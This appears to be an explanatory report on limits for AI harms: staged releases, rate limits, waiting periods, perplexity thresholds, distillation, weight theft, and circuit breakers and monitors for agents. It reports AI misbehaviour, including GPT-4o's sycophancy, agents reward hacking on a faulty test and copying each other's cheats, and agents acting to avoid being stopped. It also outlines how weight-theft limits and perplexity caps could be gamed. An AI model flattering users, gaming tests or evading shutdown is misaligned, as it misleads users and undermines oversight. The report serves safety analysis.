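A model consists mainly of its *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests there. This makes the servers an enforcement point, where the company can refuse a request, slow down an account or replace the model.

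| Stage | Who can use the model | What the company can learn | Can the company withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own agents | Faults in everyday work | Yes |
| Restricted release | Chosen organizations | What experts can do with it | Yes |
| Small trial | A sample of ordinary users | What users like and dislike | Yes |
| General release | Anyone with an account | Rare faults and real misuse | Yes |
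| Published weights | Anyone with suitable computers | Only what others report | No |

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because the company feared that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. It published a small version in February, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

An AI model's faults are easier to miss than those of ordinary software, which often fails visibly, as when CrowdStrike's file crashed computers. Bad advice can be pleasant to read, and a criminal who gets useful help has no reason to complain. A trial can reveal a fault only if the company measures something that gets worse when the fault occurs.

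### An update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Researchers call this behavior *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the behavior arose and why the company released the update anyway.

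OpenAI had trained the model partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually indicates a real problem, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Among other changes, the update altered how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

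Before the release, the update went through four kinds of test.

| Test | What it measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared questions | Math, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model's behavior felt right | Some found it slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
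| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these tests measured sycophancy specifically. The trial was particularly misleading because OpenAI had relied partly on users' ratings both to train the update and to judge it, so a fault that raised the ratings looked like an improvement. A trial with ten times as many users would have produced the same wrong answer with more apparent certainty.

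The expert testers' doubts were the best warning, but OpenAI went ahead with the release because the other results were good, a decision it later called wrong. It already tested for some other kinds of bad behavior, such as deception, but used the results mainly to track progress. Those results could alert OpenAI to a problem, whereas a failed test for dangerous misuse could block a release. OpenAI said it would now let problems of behavior and personality block a release as well, add tests for sycophancy, and sometimes offer a new model to volunteers first.

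OpenAI watched the update over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even a release to 1% of them would have reached about five million people. If OpenAI had kept the update at that stage over the weekend, it might have found the same fault while exposing far fewer people, provided that complaints from such a small group had stood out.

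Some effects take longer than a weekend to appear. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone who gradually comes to rely on a flattering chatbot may give it good ratings throughout. Restoring the old model also can't undo decisions that users have already made on the new one's advice.

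### A head start for defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

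Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Amazon's cloud service also offered the model, but only to organizations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Anthropic promised participants up to $100 million in credits to search their own systems and widely shared open-source programs for flaws.

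The main purpose of this stage was to give defenders time, rather than to look for faults in the model. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone at once, attackers could have started using it to search for flaws on the same day as the people who had to repair them. Withdrawing the model a week later would not have recovered any data stolen in the meantime.

The value of the head start depends on how soon other developers produce similar models, and Anthropic expected them to do so before long. It also depends on how quickly people install patches, as the Slammer worm showed.

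An approved list protects the model only if everyone on it guards their access. Suppose each organization has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such breach in a year is

1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40%

for the first 51 organizations. Anthropic later extended the project to about 150 more, according to the update history in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which would raise the figure to about 87%. Each additional organization can repair more software but also adds a way in. Still, a breach of one account is much less serious than a public release, because Anthropic can close the account once somebody notices.

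Anthropic also wanted to develop filters that would block the most dangerous answers, so that it could eventually offer models of this strength widely. It planned to try the filters first on a less dangerous model. Mythos 5, a later version, also went only to a small group of vetted partners. In October 2026 Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply to use its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer requests blocked.

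### A waiting period between models

AI companies use their models to help develop new ones. If each model speeds up work on the next, abilities could grow faster than people can check them. The extreme case is *full recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a legal speed limit to prevent this. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

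Anthropic adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company also delayed the full internal use of a frontier model and postponed the start of *pretraining*, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

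A 14-day wait delays the next model by less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous one. Write w for the length of the wait, and v₁ and v₂ for the speed of research with the old and the new model. During the wait the company does w × v₁ of work, which the new model would have allowed it to do in w × v₁/v₂ days. The time lost is therefore

delay per model = w × (1 − v₁/v₂)

| Research speed with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait |
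|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days | 5.5 days |
| 50% faster | 4.7 days | 20 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days |
| Ten times as fast | 12.6 days | 54 days |

A waiting period therefore delays research only slightly while new models speed it up modestly, and delays it more once they speed it up a great deal. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the 14-day offer inadequate. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but if each new model doubled the speed of research, they would delay the sixth generation's successor by only 42 days.

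The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated the effects with a much more detailed model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37. Their agreement with Lifland is weak confirmation, because any error in the shared model affects both results.

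Lifland estimates that postponing pretraining by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, but thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The delay is short because research on better methods continues in the meantime, so the later training run can start from a better design. The postponement may have done more good through the work it made possible. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

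Under the first section's definitions, a waiting period is closer to a rate limit than to a cap. It slows the growth of abilities but sets no level at which growth must stop. Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks learning to make superintelligent AI safe could take many years. That is longer than the US lead over China, so Lifland favors pausing AI research soon and negotiating an international agreement.

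### A threshold for capability

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models and commit not to cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a specific milestone. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Pachocki wanted to base the limits on perplexity, along with other measurements, and published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors.

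Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. At each step, the model gives a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Then

loss = average of −ln p

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it has fallen steadily through many generations of models, whereas tests made of exam questions keep becoming too easy.

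In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected to relying on pretraining loss. That measure takes no account of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code, among other things.

In Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 for general capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit set between those two losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

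Companies could also make their models' perplexity look worse on purpose. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity is infinite, although it may be extremely capable. A company could more subtly train a model to give one token in 50 only a hundredth of the proper probability, which would raise the loss by ln 100 ÷ 50, or about 0.09, and the perplexity by about 10%. A few lines of code could correct the probabilities when the model was used. Auditors who inspected the training program and data would probably notice crude tricks, but it may be hard to tell whether an unusual training method is a trick or an honest choice.

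Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to give models unintended goals or habits. Anthropic has thousands of training tasks for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

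Pachocki had acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the measure does not count advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues add that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A company could then use all of these methods at once and catch up quickly if it broke the agreement or the limit rose. They still support the proposal, because even a temporary limit would provide more time and companies could improve the standard later. Someone would have to enforce the limit, but the proposal does not specify who.

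### Sixteen million exchanges

Once a model is available, the developer can limit how many requests each account sends. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), such limits failed to stop three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, from copying Claude's abilities on a large scale. Anthropic accused them of *distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms did not allow these companies to distill Claude.

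The three campaigns collected more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them, Moonshot for more than 3.4 million and DeepSeek for more than 150,000. The average was

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

A customer who asks seven questions a day sends about as many in three months. If the campaigns had spread their requests evenly, a limit on each account low enough to stop them would also have blocked many ordinary customers. The companies divided their requests among accounts much as the Australian launderers divided their cash.

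They bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. A single request might not look suspicious, but variations of the same prompt could arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts, and found identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

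Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping such copying and cites the case to argue for restricting chip exports to China. But the attribution rests partly on technical records that matched particular researchers or staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic detected it. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

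Anthropic responded with stricter checks on the kinds of account the networks exploited most often, better detection of coordinated accounts, and changes meant to make its answers less useful for training. These measures can make further copying slower and more expensive, but they can't retrieve the answers the three companies already have.

### Slowing the theft of weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself and has no need to imitate it. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, a million megabytes, while the answers that customers receive are short texts. A developer can therefore limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. The time needed to copy one terabyte is

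at 10 megabytes a second: 1,000,000 ÷ 10 = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

at 100 kilobytes a second: 1,000,000 ÷ 0.1 = 10,000,000 seconds, or about 116 days

At the higher speed, a theft that began on Friday evening would be complete before midnight on Saturday, while at the lower speed the company would have almost four months to notice it. An incomplete copy of a model is probably of little use, so stopping the theft even on day 100 would prevent most of the harm. By contrast, a bank that stopped a steady theft on day 100 would already have lost most of the money the thief wanted.

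The lower limit, 100 kilobytes a second, still allows a fair amount of ordinary use. A token takes up about four bytes, so the limit allows about 25,000 tokens a second, enough for about 500 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each. A large service needs many times that capacity. If it gave ten groups of servers separate limits of 100 kilobytes a second, a thief with access to all ten could copy a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 12 days.

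Thieves could also shrink the file by storing each number with a quarter of the digits, which would reduce 116 days to 29 with some loss of quality. Someone who carries the data out of the building on a disk avoids the limit, because the data never passes through the network connection.

A cumulative cap would be difficult to apply here because legitimate answers sent at 100 kilobytes a second also add up to a terabyte in 116 days. The cap would eventually block customers unless the company could tell the two kinds of data apart. Data limits also do little against distillation, which uses the answers that customers are supposed to receive. If the answers in the three copying campaigns averaged four kilobytes, about a page and a half of text, all 16 million would total 64 gigabytes, a sixteenth of a terabyte.

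### After the weights are out

Account limits, lists of approved users and filters on the developer's servers don't restrict anyone who has the model's weights. That person can run the model on other computers, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and pass it on. Computing power still limits how many copies one person can run, but the developer can no longer block requests or count the model's users.

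Publishing a model's weights weakens these limits in much the same way whether the developer or a thief does it. If a published model turned out to have a fault like GPT-4o's, the developer could offer a corrected version but could not make anyone switch. A waiting period binds only the companies that agreed to it, so anyone else with a copy could use the model for research immediately.

Publishing a model lets outside researchers study it and lets users keep their data on their own machines. A developer that plans to publish can first use the model internally and run small trials on its own servers. But it has to find any serious fault during those stages, while it can still withdraw the model.

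Distillation can have a similar result without a leak. Anthropic warns that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that dangerous abilities would spread freely if the companies that made them then published their weights. The copy may be weaker, but the original's developer has no control over it.

### Use inside the company

Staff use a model before any customer does. Anthropic and many of its partners had been working with Mythos Preview for several weeks when the public first heard about Project Glasswing. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that in December 2026 Anthropic published measurements of three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above the company's best released model.

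Internal use can also involve more power than a customer would have. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code and hand hours of work to other agents, and says the company's engineers now produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If such a model had a harmful tendency, it could introduce errors into the company's own systems or into the training of its successor before anyone outside had access, and pausing general release would not prevent this.

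Inside the company, the 14-day wait applies only to research on improving future models' abilities. Staff can use the new model for other work straight away, so the company has to decide which projects count as capability research. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, could serve both safety and capability research.

Outsiders can't easily check such decisions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices from inside the company.

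Amodei's outline for a law goes further. It would require companies to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and it would let the government block either step. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over its use, because the science of measuring these risks is still poor.

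## Which AI harms such limits can cover

A cap can cover AI harms that are mostly financial, such as a runaway bill. It usually only delays an attack that spreads between systems, and it doesn't cover harms that a single action can cause, such as help with making a transmissible pathogen. AI agents tend to make the same mistakes at the same time, which weakens caps on individual agents. Researchers disagree about whether limits that react to events can do anything about irreversible harm.

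### The cases side by side

| Limit | What it counted | Where it could block | Automatic? | What went around it | Could anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's slow mode for single stocks, 2010 | Price moves in one share | One exchange | Yes | Orders sent to other exchanges | Partly, by cancelling trades |
| China's market-wide halt, 2016 | Fall in a share index | Both stock exchanges | Yes | Selling before the halt | Not for those who had sold |
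| Knight Capital's account limit, 2012 | Value of unmatched positions | Nowhere | No | All the faulty orders | No |
| Citigroup's hard blocks, 2022 | Size of each order | The order system | Yes | Hundreds of smaller orders | No |
| Contactless card limits | Money or taps since the last PIN | The card or the bank | Yes | Several stolen cards | Yes, by refunds |
| Commonwealth Bank's deposit machines | Notes per deposit | The machine | Yes | More deposits and more accounts | Mostly not |
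| CrowdStrike's staged code releases | Computers with the new code | The update servers | Yes, until the next stage | A data file sent to everyone | Slowly, by repairs |
| Virus throttle | New contacts per second | Each machine with a throttle | Yes | Machines without one | Partly, by cleaning machines |
| AI agent budgets | Money, tokens or rounds | A program outside the agent | Yes | Cheap actions, such as deleting data | Only with a backup |
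| Claude's account limits | Requests per account | Anthropic's servers | Yes | About 24,000 accounts | No |

Nine of these ten limits blocked actions automatically, but each could be bypassed. Usually the harm came through a route the limit did not cover, or from many actions that were each below the limit.

### What a cap needs

A cap can limit a harm only if the quantity it counts rises with that harm. The command that deleted Jason Lemkin's database cost a few cents at most, so a spending cap could not have stopped it. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve researchers, gives another example. Monitors might count a coding agent's destructive operations without recording what those operations affect. The count would then stay the same if the agent switched from a scratch copy of a program to the main one, and adding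 more monitors of the same kind would not help.

The cap also has to apply to the total. Citigroup limited each order and Commonwealth Bank limited each deposit, so large sums got through in pieces. For AI agents that grant refunds or change credit limits, Aldridge and Krawciw propose sending any action above a ceiling to a person for approval and adding a ceiling on the total.

A limit can cover a harm only if every action that causes it passes through the point where the limit is enforced. CrowdStrike's staged releases, for example, covered its program code but not the file that crashed 8.5 million computers.

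A limit has to be connected to whatever it is supposed to stop, and Knight's account limit was not. Tests can reveal such gaps, but only if they include faults the designers did not anticipate. Bhardwaj and colleagues' repaired checks rejected all 209 pieces of work in a test set that had been deliberately spoiled. When the researchers later spoiled work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of the newly spoiled pieces.

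A limit that reacts to a measurement has to react in time. Nagaraj and Lee express this as

time to detect + time to react < time until the harm passes the acceptable level

In one example, a trading agent's borrowing drifts upwards and reaches its limit in 20 seconds. The monitor needs about 35 readings to detect the problem reliably. If it takes a reading every 0.1 seconds, it detects the drift in about 3.5 seconds, well before the limit. If it takes one every 30 seconds, detection takes more than 17 minutes, which is too late. The Therac-25's shutoff failed for the same reason.

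These limits can cover a harm only if whatever gets through before they take effect is tolerable. For example, a bank can refund £300 to a cardholder, but Anthropic could not retrieve the answers that three companies had copied from Claude.

Finally, the limit itself must not do much harm. Trading firms that paused in 2010 left other investors without buyers, and the prospect of a halt probably sped up the selling in China in 2016. Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which each AI agent reached its limit after losing 3% of a full position. When agents simply stopped trading at that point, they did not deepen a crash that had begun elsewhere. When they sold their shares, as an ordinary stop-loss order does, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits.

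### Eight AI harms

Runaway spending meets all these conditions, so a spending cap covers it. The harm is the money spent, and every paid request passes through the provider. The customer still needs a single budget for all its agents, as the 826 parallel Codex tasks showed.

A cap also limits most of the losses a firm can suffer from its own trading errors, because the firm's orders leave through systems it controls. It protects the rest of the market less well. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 6% of the runs with 400 agents and a fake headline ended in a crash despite the loss limits, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Adding the automatic order freeze prevented these crashes but also caused false alarms in calm markets, about 0.6 an hour with agents based on one model and 2.4 with another.

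A limit on each account only slows fraud that is spread across many accounts. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes tying every agent, including those created by other agents, to a verified legal owner. It also proposes requiring a deposit for risky tasks, which the owner would lose if the agent misbehaved. If each of the 24,000 accounts used to copy Claude had needed a $1,000 deposit, the copying companies would have had to risk $24 million, but honest customers would have had to put down $1,000 per account too.

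Limiting only some agents delays a self-spreading attack but doesn't stop it, because the attack can keep growing through agents without limits, as worms did through machines without throttles. A platform that carries all its agents' messages could keep an outbreak small by capping the total number of readers each agent reaches. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents run by one organization, agents run by several organizations under shared rules, and agents on the open internet. No central authority can impose such a cap on everyone on the open internet.

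Caps do not protect against an AI helping someone make a transmissible pathogen. The damage does not depend on how many answers the person received, and an outbreak would keep spreading after the AI company had closed the account. A rate limit may slow someone who tries many ways around a model's refusals, but one success could be enough. Protection has to come earlier, for example from keeping the dangerous ability out of the model or giving access only to vetted researchers. A developer can no longer restrict access once it has published the model's weights.

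Slow harms can also go undetected if each day's figure stays below the threshold. Suppose an automated system wrongly rejects 100 customers on a normal day, and an alarm goes off at 150. If the number rises to 110 and stays there, the alarm never goes off. A *cumulative sum chart*, a method from the 1950s, adds up each day's excess over, say, 105, with the total never falling below zero. After ten days at 110, the total reaches 50. This method works only if somebody measures the harm and knows what is normal, which is much harder for harms such as people's growing reliance on a flattering chatbot.

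A cap covers little of the danger of military escalation. A government can limit what its own automated systems may do without human approval, but the other side's response may cause most of the harm. Two systems could provoke increasingly strong responses from each other while each stays within its own limits, as trading programs can. A mandatory pause delays escalation and may prevent it by giving people time to recognize a false alarm. However, a government that expects a pause to leave it vulnerable has a reason to act before the pause begins, much like a shareholder who fears being unable to sell during a trading halt.

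An AI system that acts to avoid being stopped could defeat the limit. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the legal side of halting AI agents, lists six places where people can intervene: the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the hardware and the power supply. Stopping the agent at one of them does not stop the whole system. If the agent loses one tool, for example, its program may try another. A cap therefore limits such a system only while the system can neither change the cap nor act through a route outside it. Tomašev and colleagues add that people who stop an agent also have to find every task it has passed on to others.

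### Many agents, one mistake

Suppose 10,000 agents each have a cap of $500 a day and a 1% chance each day of failing and losing the full amount. If they fail independently, about 100 fail each day, and the total loss stays close to $50,000. If they all have the same fault, they lose nothing on about 99 days out of 100 and $5 million on the other. The average loss and the worst case are the same, but the worst case is much more likely with a shared fault. A company whose agents share a fault could easily see no losses in the first 50 days and wrongly conclude that there was no danger.

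In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured how alike models are in this respect. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' views, and the gap between a share's price and its true value. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, since buying an underpriced share is the right response. The remainder shows how the model reacts to everything else.

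Write σ² for the variance of this remainder in a single model, ρ for the average correlation between models, and N for the number of agents. The variance of the agents' average is

(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the part of the variance that is divided by N but does not change ρσ², the *risk floor*. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about one half. Ten such models together would have a variance of about 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. A million would still have a variance of about 0.010.

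The correlation was higher between more capable models. It did not differ significantly between models from the same company and models from different companies, so buying from several suppliers may do little to reduce it. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, which mixed three companies' models, one fake headline still crashed the market in 92% of runs with 200 agents and in every run with 400. Ross and colleagues' evidence on capability is weaker than it appears, because their 21 pairs came from only seven models. Each model appears in six pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

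Similar behavior is not always harmful. The researchers also simulated a market for one share, and when the information was accurate, the price followed the true value more closely as more of the traders were AI models. They then showed every AI trader eight comments per round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between the price and the true value was five to seven times as large as with traders who bought and sold at random. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The result shows that shared misinformation can make AI traders distort prices instead of improving them. It does not show how often this will happen, because real investors rarely see such unanimous misinformation and each setting was run only three times.

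Aldridge and Krawciw would monitor the combined total for all agents that depend on the same model, because one update from the supplier can change every agent's behavior at once.

Monitoring has the same weakness. Nagaraj and Lee apply the same formula to the errors of several monitors. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five monitors together still have 60% of the error variance of one, and adding more cannot bring it below 50%. Five programs that read the same log are a typical case, since a false entry in the log causes errors in all of them.

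### Faults that agents learn from each other

Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents solved programming problems in which one test was faulty. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it.

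Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Of the agents that saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Blocking the cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated anyway. A limit that blocks a harmful action may therefore also need to hide it from other agents, or they will keep trying it until one attempt gets through. Warnings also reduced cheating. After three rounds, 30% of the agents in the networks were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if the honest agents posted warnings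 about the faulty test.

The models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. In the networks, no model cheated on the next problem. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the experiments are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

### Circuit breakers for an economy of agents

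Tomašev and colleagues think AI that can match people at all kinds of work may first appear as a network of more limited agents that hire one another. They propose that such agents trade in controlled markets with circuit breakers. A breaker might trip when transactions between agents suddenly become more frequent, when one group takes an unusual share of computing power, or when agents create new tools unusually fast.

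The market would first raise fees or impose rate limits on the agents involved, and in a serious case it would pause everything except essential activity. It would reopen fully only after someone had worked out what happened. South Korea's stock exchange takes a similar graduated approach with its sidecars and market-wide halts.

The breakers are one of many protections in the proposal, and the researchers say they work well together only if they tend to fail for different reasons. Suppose four protections each miss 10% of dangerous events. If their failures are independent, one event in 10,000 gets past all four, but if they all miss the same events, one in ten does. For protections that rely on similar AI models, the rate would probably be somewhere between the two.

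### The argument that only prevention works

Nagaraj and Lee argue, with two proofs, that no amount of monitoring and intervention while a system runs can lower the risk of an irreversible event. They hold that only measures taken beforehand, such as removing an agent's permission to make payments, can lower that risk.

The simpler proof divides the harm from an agent into a recoverable and an irreversible part. Review and reversibility (such as backups) can bring the recoverable part as close to zero as the company likes. For the irreversible part, the proof assumes

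remaining harm = irreversible harm × (1 − share prevented)

The two researchers leave review out of this line because they assume it cannot intercept the irreversible action. If the company prevents nothing, all of the irreversible harm remains, however much it spends on review and backups.

An example with invented figures illustrates this. An irreversible event costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of an agent's sessions, so the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is at least about $29,500 (0.59 × $50,000). The company in the example accepts no more than $2,500, so it has to prevent some of these events or not use the agent.

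The other proof follows the agent over time. It assumes that the irreversible act takes no time at all, and that the rate Λ at which such acts occur depends only on what the agent is able to do. Monitors can correct the agent's other behavior, but they do not change Λ. The number of irreversible acts in a period T then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for events that occur at random at a steady rate, with mean Λ × T. Therefore

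chance of at least one irreversible act = 1 − e^(−ΛT)

This formula does not depend on the number of monitors, how often they check or how quickly they respond. If such an act occurs once in ten years on average, the chance of at least one in five years is 39%. If the company removes the permissions that allow half of these acts, the chance falls to 22%.

### Does the assumption hold?

The mathematics is correct, but the result comes almost entirely from the assumptions. If interventions cannot change how often something happens, they cannot change the chance that it happens. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result depends on how a system is built and that people have to justify the assumption for each system.

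Review can sometimes block irreversible actions. If it blocks a share q of them, the minimum loss in the simpler proof falls to 1 − q times its original size. In the researchers' simulation, the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions was about $148,000, because most irreversible events cost more than the $50,000 minimum. Review would have to block about 98% of these events to bring that average below $2,500. That is demanding but may be possible, since Vaid's AI reviewer caught more than 99% of the cheats, although they were all of one kind and nobody had designed them to fool it.

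Many irreversible acts also have warning signs. Suppose an agent that has started to misbehave has a 1% chance per hour of doing something irreversible. If it carries on for 100 hours, the chance that it does so at least once is 63%. If a circuit breaker halts it after one hour, the chance is 1%. The proof excludes this benefit by assuming that interventions change neither the rate of irreversible acts nor how long the misbehavior lasts. That assumption is reasonable when the irreversible act is the first sign of trouble, but not when the agent has already been probing forbidden systems for hours.

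The formula also gives the chance of at least one irreversible act, not how many there will be. In the Therac-25 accident in Tyler, for example, an automatic lock after the first overdose would have prevented the second. When a harm consists of many separate injuries, a circuit breaker can still save most of the victims.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as prevention. Nagaraj and Lee include hard limits on orders before they reach the market, so their proof does not count against most of the caps in the table. Tomašev and colleagues also propose measures of this kind, including human checks before an agent's payments or messages leave the controlled market. The substantive disagreement is about breakers that trip on signs of unusual activity. These breakers can help with harms that build up or repeat, but Nagaraj and Lee are right that they cannot stop a single irreversible act that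 comes without warning.

### What a mandatory delay changes

A delay between an agent's request and the resulting action gives reviewers a chance to cancel the action. The main assumption of both proofs then fails, because review can intercept the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that an irreversible action becomes more like a reversible one as the delay grows longer than the time needed to detect a problem and react. They classify mandatory delays as prevention because someone has to build them into the system beforehand.

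Suppose the time reviewers need to recognize and cancel a harmful action follows an exponential distribution with a mean of ten minutes. The share of harmful actions that gets through a delay of d minutes is then e^(−d/10). The table also shows the share that gets through if reviewers cannot recognize one harmful action in ten, no matter how long they look.

| Delay | Gets through if reviewers can recognize every harmful action | Gets through if they cannot recognize 10% |
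|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 43% |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 14% |
| 1 hour | 0.2% | 10% |

The first half hour of delay provides most of the benefit. After that, better information helps more than a longer delay, because most of the remaining harm comes from actions that look harmless.

Delays suit payments, deletions and software releases, which can often wait. They work poorly for defending a network against a fast attack, where waiting an hour may be more dangerous than acting immediately. A delay on a chatbot's answer has to come before the user sees it, and few users would accept an hour's wait.

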